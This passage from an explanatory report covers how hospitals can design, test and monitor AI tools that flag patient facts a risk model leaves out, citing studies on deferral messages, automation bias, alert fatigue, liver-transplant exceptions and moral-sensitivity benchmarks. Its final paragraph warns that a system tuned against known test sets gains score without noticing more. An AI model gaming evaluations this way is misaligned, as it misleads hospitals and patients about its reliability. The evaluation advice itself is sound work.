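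Showing participants which inputs the algorithm used reduced their errors by 25%, even though they couldn't see how it combined them. Another version, which encouraged people to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of their private information, reduced errors by 34%. These results are more encouraging than those from the house-price study. Part of the difference may be that even the people without notices in that study learned from practice rounds what the model lacked.

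*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* supports a similar approach with a mathematical argument. It compares asking people for a new forecast with asking how far to adjust the algorithm's forecast for information the algorithm didn't use. In the paper's simplified models, asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions because human forecasts contain random error. A flag could therefore include the question "How much should the apixaban change the 2.5% estimate?" rather than a request for the doctor to estimate the patient's risk from scratch.

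### Telling people that the system has deferred

A system can also withhold its advice and tell the user that it has done so. Experiments suggest that people then decide differently than they would have alone, although designers often assume they don't.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, showed 198 people 80 photographs from wildlife cameras and asked whether each contained an animal. A deferral rule had picked all the photographs for a person to judge. People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told that the AI had deferred. The researchers think the message made people expect a hard picture and concentrate more. Showing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy overall. When the prediction was wrong and people weren't told that the AI had deferred, they were right only 41.9% of the time, worse than guessing.

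Clinicians reacted less well in a more complicated task. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none. The AI gave a separate prediction for each condition. For one group, it withheld the predictions the researchers knew were wrong, along with a few right ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead.

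| On the conditions where the AI was usually wrong | No AI | AI prediction shown | AI deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the bad predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the AI had found nothing, although they had all ticked a box confirming that the message could appear whether or not the AI had predicted the condition. Or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention away from the withheld ones. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had not used such tools at work and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference properly.

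The bleeding tool could cause the same misreading. If it displays "Bleeding risk: low. Home circumstances: not assessed", a hurried doctor may conclude that nothing is wrong at home. Adding "ask who can be there tonight" after "not assessed" gives the doctor a way to address the gap.

There is also an argument for withholding the recommendation until the doctor has asked. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a decision-maker who suffers an extra loss when a decision against the algorithm turns out badly, perhaps because of an audit or a complaint. Let *a* be the ordinary loss from an unnecessary admission, *w* the loss from a wrong discharge, and Δ the extra loss from an unnecessary admission that went against the tool's advice. When the tool recommends discharge, the doctor admits a patient only if her risk is above

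(*a* + Δ) / (*a* + *w* + Δ).

With *a* = 1, *w* = 19 and Δ = 0, the threshold is the usual 5%. If the doctor dreads an unnecessary admission twice as much when the tool advised against it, Δ is 1 and the threshold rises to 9.5%. A doctor who thinks the apixaban brings the patient's risk to 8% would then send her home, although admission would be better. In this model, the threshold returns to 5% if the tool makes no recommendation.

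Conditional advice is a compromise in which the tool recommends discharge only if the doctor has ruled out the listed facts. A doctor who finds one of them can then admit the patient without going against the tool. This is a reason to expect conditional advice to work well, but none of these experiments tested it. Their tasks also had right answers or clearly better options, so they give no direct evidence about flags for moral omissions.

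### Alert fatigue

People who see too many warnings start to ignore them, which is known as alert fatigue. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on clinical software in which large numbers of recommendations substantially reduced how many of them staff accepted. It also describes a study of radiologists in three departments. In two, the radiologists found the AI's input so demanding to evaluate that they stopped using it.

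One experiment tested whether advising less often helps. In it, 455 people each made eight financial decisions. The AI advised roughly half of them every time. For the rest, it showed "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions. The researchers then measured how often people switched to the AI's choice on the last two decisions, when everyone received advice.

Among people who rated their own financial skill highly, acceptance was 38.2% with constant advice and 53.3% with selective advice. Among the others, it was 73.4% with constant advice and 68.1% with selective advice, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-rated experts also found selective advice less tiring, and their acceptance had declined less by the end.

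Doctors might react like these experts, but the study can't show that. Its "experts" were the 115 members of the public who rated their own skill highest. In the two situations where the other version stayed silent, the version that always advised recommended one good option, even to people who had already chosen an equally good one. So pointless advice may have annoyed the experts. That would still be a warning to hospitals, because a flag that can't change the decision is also pointless advice.

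A general disclaimer would appear for all 1,000 patients in the example, while flags for the 30 who take a blood thinner and the 50 who are sole carers would appear for at most 80. The hospital can keep the number of flags down by recording how often each one leads staff to ask a question or change a plan, then removing or rewriting those that rarely do.

### Exception points for liver transplants

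Once staff start to act on flags, a hospital needs rules for the exceptions they make. The American system for allocating donated livers is a long-standing example. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules, ranks most patients by MELD, a score of how badly the liver is working, calculated mainly from blood tests. The score can understate the danger to somebody with liver cancer, whose liver may still work fairly well.

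A patient's hospital can therefore ask for a higher score, called an exception. Patients who meet set criteria for one of nine diagnoses, including liver cancer and cystic fibrosis, get one automatically (OPTN, 2025). Other requests go to the National Liver Review Board, a group of representatives from transplant hospitals. Under OPTN's *Proposal to Establish a National Liver Review Board*, the hospital has to name the score it wants, justify it medically, and explain how the patient compares with others who have that score. The board has 21 days to decide, and the hospital can appeal a refusal.

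OPTN (2020) advises the board to give extra points only where there is adequate evidence that a complication raises the risk of death. The board therefore considers facts the score leaves out only if they help predict death, so being the only carer of a three-year-old would not qualify. This limit is easier to defend for livers than for hospital beds, because moving one patient up the list moves others down.

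At the end of 2024, 18.3% of adults on the waiting list had an exception, according to Kwong, Lake and colleagues in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*. Liver cancer accounted for 14.1 percentage points and all other reasons for 4.2. UPMC's *Denied Candidates for MELD Score Exception Requests for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) reports that the board approved 84% of the 4,179 liver-cancer requests that didn't qualify for automatic approval between July 2022 and July 2024. The patients it turned down tended to have more aggressive cancers.

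Critics argued that the earlier system gave exceptions too freely. Regional boards made the decisions, most boards used their own criteria, and many exception scores rose every three months as long as the patient still qualified. OPTN acknowledged that patients without exceptions were more likely to die while waiting than patients with them, and needed higher scores to get a transplant. *Fair is fair* adds that exceptions were most common in the regions where livers were least scarce, and attributes a steady rise in the typical score at transplant to them. As more patients get extra points, everyone else needs a higher score to get a transplant.

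OPTN tightened the rules in stages:

- In 2015 it made liver-cancer patients wait six months for an exception score of 28 and capped their scores at 34, as Marshall (2025), in *Evaluating Racial Disparities in Liver Transplant Rates for Patients With HCC*, reports.
- In 2019 the national board replaced the regional ones. The new rules ended the automatic increases and gave most adults with a standard exception a score three points below the median at which local patients received a transplant.
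- In 2022 OPTN began to calculate that median around the donor's hospital. Before then, two equally urgent patients at neighbouring transplant hospitals could have different exception scores, as Schumacher (2025), in *Median MELD at Transplant Around the Donor Hospital Two-Year Monitoring Report*, explains.

*High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests* reports that the national board sped up decisions and lowered approval rates without affecting deaths among waiting patients. Kwong and colleagues report that the gap in transplant rates between patients with and without exceptions has narrowed considerably since 2019. Other changes in those years, such as a large increase in donated livers, may have contributed.

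In July 2023, OPTN also changed the score itself by adding sex and albumin, a blood protein. Transplant rates for men and women then became more similar, although women on the list still died more often. A hospital could handle apixaban the same way, starting with a flag, then making a standard rule, and finally adding a field to the score.

The hospital also has to decide what happens when nobody responds to a flag. If the liver board misses its 21-day deadline, the patient gets the requested score. An emergency department would need a deadline of perhaps an hour. For the 34-year-old, the safer default is to stay until a doctor has read the flag, provided somebody is with her child.

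## Testing whether the system notices

A deadline and a safe default help a patient only if the system raises a flag. Before a hospital relies on the system, someone has to measure how many of the cases that need a flag get one, and how many flags waste the doctor's time.

### The same case with one line changed

The most direct test gives the system the same case several times and changes a single line. For the 34-year-old, a tester could take the nurse's note, leave out the apixaban, and add one of these:

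| Line in the note | Right response |
|---|---|
| "Lives alone with her three-year-old, no family nearby." | Flag |
| "Lives with her husband, who is at home with their three-year-old." | No flag |
| "Was in the local paper last month for winning the lottery." | No flag |

The line about the husband also mentions the child, so a system that reacts to any mention of a toddler fails. The lottery win is unusual but irrelevant, so a system that flags anything unusual fails too. A flag should count as right only if it names the right fact, so a warning about the patient's pulse would be wrong even on the note that needs a flag.

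A system that flags every note finds every sole carer but never gets all three notes right. One that flags each note with a 50% chance gets all three right one time in eight. A tool that takes in only the nine fields receives the same input for all three notes, so it can't pass.

A fourth note could say nothing about her home, and the system should then ask about it. *PSEBench* (2026), a test of how models sort reports of patient safety incidents, includes 1,362 cases with a fact missing. Most of the Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 models asked about one question per case, while the specialist medical models almost never asked any. Llama 3.1 8B asked four or more questions in most cases but rarely found the missing fact. Testers should therefore check what a question is about, not just whether the system asks one.

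The right response is easier to define when the system has a field for the missing fact. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) gives a model an incomplete case and a clinical score, and asks it to answer "Met", "Not met" or "Unable to determine". Suppose the criterion is a Glasgow-Blatchford score of 0 or 1 and the patient's haemoglobin is missing. If her only point so far is for her pulse, a haemoglobin of 11 would raise her score to 2, so the answer is "Unable to determine". If she had also fainted, she would already have 3 points, so the answer would be "Not met" whatever her haemoglobin. A tester can work out the right answer by checking every possible haemoglobin result. Nobody can check every possible fact about a patient's life, so people have to agree case by case on the right response to an omitted feature.

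### How many flags are right

Sensitivity is the share of cases with a decisive omitted feature that the system flags. The false-flag rate is the share of all other cases that it flags. A doctor who reads the flags will care most about the share of flags that are right, which also depends on how common decisive features are. If π is the share of cases that have one, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-flag rate, then

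share of flags that are right = π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*).

Suppose that 30 of 1,000 cases have a decisive omitted feature and the system's sensitivity is 80%.

| | False-flag rate of 10% | False-flag rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Right flags | 24 | 24 |
| Missed cases | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong flags | 97 | about 10 |
| Share of flags that are right | 20% | 71% |

At a 10% false-flag rate, only one flag in five is right. Catching every out-of-scope case would barely raise that share, to 30 of 127 flags. Cutting the false-flag rate to 1% instead would make about seven in ten flags right.

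At the invented values used earlier, the hospital could accept even the 97 wrong flags. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take a senior doctor 32 hours, and finding just one patient on a blood thinner is worth about 30 staff hours. Alert fatigue is the greater danger. If doctors ignore half the flags, the system in effect finds 12 of the 30 patients.

A paired test makes the flags look more reliable than they are, because so many of its notes need one. A third of the notes in the table above do, so on 300 such notes the same system, with a 10% false-flag rate, would produce 80 right flags and 20 wrong ones. A buyer told that 80% of the flags were right would be badly misled. The hospital should estimate π from its own patients. It should also measure the false-flag rate on a long run of ordinary notes, because the lines about the husband and the lottery are meant to trigger false flags,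 and most real notes are less likely to trigger them.

Small tests give imprecise estimates. If a system flags 80 of 100 notes that need flagging, its true sensitivity could easily be anywhere from 72% to 88%. Testers need about 300 ordinary notes without a false flag to be 95% sure that the false-flag rate is below 1%.

### Keeping the comparison fair

Writing hundreds of such notes by hand is slow, so testers may want a language model to do it. But when *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) asked models to make a small change to a clinical case that would change the answer, valid changes were uncommon. Of 672 failed attempts, 385 left the answer the same and 175 changed more of the case than necessary. A pair of notes with the same answer would penalise a system for correctly ignoring a trivial difference. People who didn't design the system should therefore confirm that the decisive line changes what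 ought to be done and that the other lines don't.

The format also shouldn't reveal which version the system has. Yang and Wu hid from their models any label showing how complete each record was. Using lines of similar length, in the same place in the note, serves the same purpose.

Another common design removes a whole category of information. Wong and colleagues hid one of six categories at a time, including social history, where a nurse would probably record the child. But they measured the loss in diagnostic accuracy, and leaving out the child would not reduce accuracy, because she has no bearing on why her mother is bleeding.

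Each note needs several runs with the settings the hospital will use. One of these is temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), changing the temperature alone can move violation rates in tests of AI agents by up to 48 percentage points. The wording and order of the instructions matter too. In *The Fragility of Moral Judgment in Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) found that superficial edits to a dilemma had little effect on whom models blamed, but changing the point of view or asking for the verdict before the explanation had more. Verdicts were least stable in borderline cases, where a flag would be most useful.

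### Finding the relevant fact in a messy story

In the 2025 study of buried facts described earlier, Kilov and colleagues used moral stories to test the six models and the lay people on five skills, only one of which was picking out relevant features. For each skill, raters chose the better of two answers, with 590 raters for the 12 published stories and 586 for the 12 new ones.

A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turned these choices into scores. If two answerers have scores *a* and *b*, the chance that a rater prefers the first is 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*a* − *b*)). With lay people at 0, the highest score for picking out relevant features in the published stories was GPT-4o's 0.33, which means that raters would prefer its answer 58% of the time. The table shows how many of the six models differed significantly from lay people:

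| Skill | Better, published stories | Better, new stories | Worse, new stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking out morally relevant features | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Weighing their importance | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Giving reasons why they matter | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaching a clear conclusion | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Saying what else it would help to know | 4 | 1 | 0 |

No model did worse than lay people on any skill with the published stories. The exception in the last row is Gemini 1.5 Flash. On the new stories, it was better than lay people at saying what else it needed to know but worse at picking out the features already present. A model could overlook the child in a nurse's note and still ask a good question about the patient's home, so a hospital should test the two skills separately. Professional philosophers also responded to the new stories, and raters judged them no better than lay people on any skill.

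One of the new stories closely resembles a case outside a schema. Ethan, a volunteer for a cat rescue, visits a home to see whether it is suitable for a cat. Along with the weather and a passing train, the story mentions three thin children in worn clothes who try to hug him. He reports that the home is unsuitable. A checklist for cat adoption would lead to the same conclusion, but it has no field for the children.

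The two experiments used different stories, human answers and raters (mostly North American in the first, mostly British in the second), so the irrelevant details may not be the only reason the models did worse. Raters also chose the better of two answers, so the results don't show how often a model missed the decisive fact and can't be used to estimate sensitivity.

Newer models have replaced all six, and a later test from the same group is more encouraging. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) tested eight 2026 models on 1,000 short cases, each in a clean version and in noisy versions that added irrelevant detail, an unrelated anecdote, or an earlier chat about something else. The models listed the morally relevant features of each version, and a program scored how similar in meaning the lists were. On average, each model's clean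 and noisy lists scored between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. A much smaller, older model often scored no higher than the unrelated cases did, so the measure can detect failure.

This design compares each case with itself, which fixes a weakness of the 2025 study, but it could still hide a missed fact. Suppose a list has ten features. Nine have a match in the noisy version at 0.87, but the closest match for the tenth, the child, is only 0.60. The average is still 0.84. The researchers also merged the lists from three runs before comparing them. If a model lists the child in only half its runs, she appears in the merged list 88% of the time, but a doctor will see only one run. The researchers warn that stability is necessary but not sufficient, because a model that gave the same generic list for every case would be perfectly stable.

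In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether irrelevant material affects models' moral verdicts. They collected 60 distractors, half of them short texts and half images, which were pleasant (a picnic), neutral or unpleasant (a foul smell). Putting one before a moral question often shifted the answer. In dilemmas with no clear answer, text distractors shifted the probability of choosing an action by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. Where one option was clearly right, unpleasant texts made one small model 30 points less likely to choose it. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help. Neither did letting a model reason first, though they tried this on only one model.

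Most of these models had only 3 or 4 billion parameters, and the effects were smaller for GPT-4.1, the largest. In the questions with a clear answer, unpleasant texts lowered the chance of the right choice by at most 9 points compared with neutral texts, so much of the 30-point drop may have come from adding any text at all. In another dataset, though, an unpleasant text made one model 53 points more likely to call an action wrong than a neutral text did. A tester who compares the lottery note only with a note that has no extra line can't separate the effect of what the line says from the effect of adding a line. The set should therefore also include a note with a dull, irrelevant line, such as where the patient parked.

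The 2026 study of moral features used Shaw and colleagues' text distractors and found that the models' lists of considerations stayed stable. This doesn't conflict with Shaw and colleagues' result, because the 2026 study tested much more capable models, and a model can list the same considerations twice and still reach different verdicts. A hospital should therefore check both the facts named in the flag and the advice that goes with it.

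Asking a model for the morally relevant features of a case tells it that the case has some. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that tests should check whether a model recognises this without being told. For the bleeding patient, the test should use the question a doctor would actually ask, "Can she go home?"

### Scoring assumptions and defeaters

A grader who checks only whether a model flagged a case will miss a model that reaches the right advice by assuming a fact it was never given. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also scores the reasoning. For each of 1,000 dilemmas, an expert in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for a good answer, and a second expert reviewed them. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important), and a perfect response meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones.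 A language model judges which criteria a response meets.

Several of the instructions for writing the criteria suit omitted features well. A response should not make unwarranted assumptions about background conditions or people's motives. If it needs an assumption to continue, it should state that assumption, and it may work out what would follow from a different one. It should also identify important defeaters, which are conditions that would change how the reasoning should go. For the 34-year-old, "she can go home, assuming another adult is there tonight" would count as a stated assumption, and "unless she is alone with the child" would count as a defeater.

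These belong to a category called "identifying". The models tested date from 2025, and their reasoning satisfied between 32% and 69% of the criteria in this category, compared with 72% to 86% of those on avoiding harmful advice. The "identifying" category also covers ordinary moral considerations, so its score doesn't show how often a model named a defeater. Some of the differences between models arise because several companies release only summaries of their models' reasoning, which limited what the researchers could see.

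Adding up weights is a problem for safety testing because missing a critical criterion lowers the score only slightly. An average dilemma has 23 criteria with a total weight of about 52, so a single critically important criterion makes up about 6% of the score. A response could miss the child, meet every other criterion, and still get about 94%. A hospital that borrows this method should report the decisive criterion separately and treat missing it as a failure, however good the rest of the response is.

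### Features that the designers did not foresee

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* that a system has to work out which features of a situation matter before it can apply any moral principle, and that no general method exists for doing this. Test designers therefore use the features they thought of themselves. A high score shows that a system notices those features, but not whether it would notice others.

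The objection applies strongly to the paired test. Whoever writes the line about the sole carer has already thought of sole carers and could have added a field for them. The cases that most need a flag involve facts that nobody on the team has considered.

A fact can be familiar to the designers and still be new to the system. They could write examples about twenty kinds of fact, use fifteen kinds to train or instruct the system, and test it on the other five. If it flags the sole carers in its examples but misses a patient who looks after a frail parent, it has learned only to recognise the kinds of fact it was shown. The test shows whether the system can notice new kinds, though the same few people still thought of all twenty.

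People who don't know the schema can supply others. The hospital could ask ward nurses, social workers and former patients to describe someone for whom going home would have been wrong, without showing them the nine fields. If two groups do this separately, comparing their lists also gives a rough estimate of how many kinds of fact remain undiscovered. Suppose one group names 20 kinds and the other names 25, with 10 on both lists. The second group has found half of the first group's facts. If it also found half of all the relevant facts, the total is about 50, of which the groups have named 35. The true total is probably higher, because both groups tend to think of the same obvious facts.

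Cases from practice depend less on anybody's imagination than invented ones do. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that only 14 used cases from real life and only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. They suggest using the full raw records of working AI agents, not just the moments when something important happens. A hospital could use the complete notes of 1,000 consecutive patients, most of whom would need no flag. A reviewer still has to decide which facts mattered, and can overlook the same things as a designer. Complaints, override notes and later conversations with patients help because they come from people who had no part in the design.

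Kierans and colleagues also criticise MoReBench because one version of its score rewards short responses, and so may favour models that tick off criteria without showing their reasoning. This matters less for a flag, which should be short anyway. Their main point, that no test can measure how often a system misses facts nobody has thought of, still holds. But a system that misses well-known facts is unlikely to notice unforeseen ones, so failing a paired test is still a good reason to reject a system.

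### Monitoring after release

Once the system is in use, the hospital should log every case, including those without a flag. Each entry should include the text the system received, any flag it raised and the fact it identified, what the doctor asked and decided, the reason for any override, and what happened to the patient. If a doctor overrides the system in an unflagged case, the system may have missed a fact, though doctors also override for poor reasons.

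A reviewer should judge a flag about a sole carer by asking whether the flagged fact was true and whether it could properly have changed the decision, because outcomes can't show whether a flag or an override was right. For a few weeks before launch, the hospital can also run the system without showing its flags to staff, to see what doctors notice and do without them.

Reviewers can't measure the system's sensitivity from flagged cases alone, because all the cases it misses are unflagged. In the example with a 10% false-flag rate, 879 of the 1,000 cases have no flag, and six of them should have had one. A reviewer who checks 100 of the 879 at random has a roughly even chance of finding none of the six.

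A larger sample gives a usable estimate. Among 10,000 patients, the same system would make 240 correct flags and leave 8,790 cases unflagged. If the hospital checks 1,000 of the unflagged cases and finds seven misses, the best estimate for all 8,790 is about 62 misses, so sensitivity is about 80%. Sampling error alone means the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 65% to 91%. The hospital can get a more precise estimate from the same number of checks by including more patients whose advice a single fact could easily reverse, such as those just below the threshold for admission, and then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

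The records won't include facts that nobody wrote down, so someone also has to phone a sample of the patients who went home and ask whether anything about their situation made the advice hard to follow. At five minutes a call, 1,000 calls take 83 hours. Staff should follow up separately with patients who don't answer, because some may be back in hospital.

Each confirmed miss can become a new set of paired notes. The hospital should rerun all the sets whenever the supplier changes the model or somebody edits its instructions. It should also withhold some sets from the people who tune the system. Otherwise they will gradually fit the system to the test, and its score will rise even if it notices no more than before.
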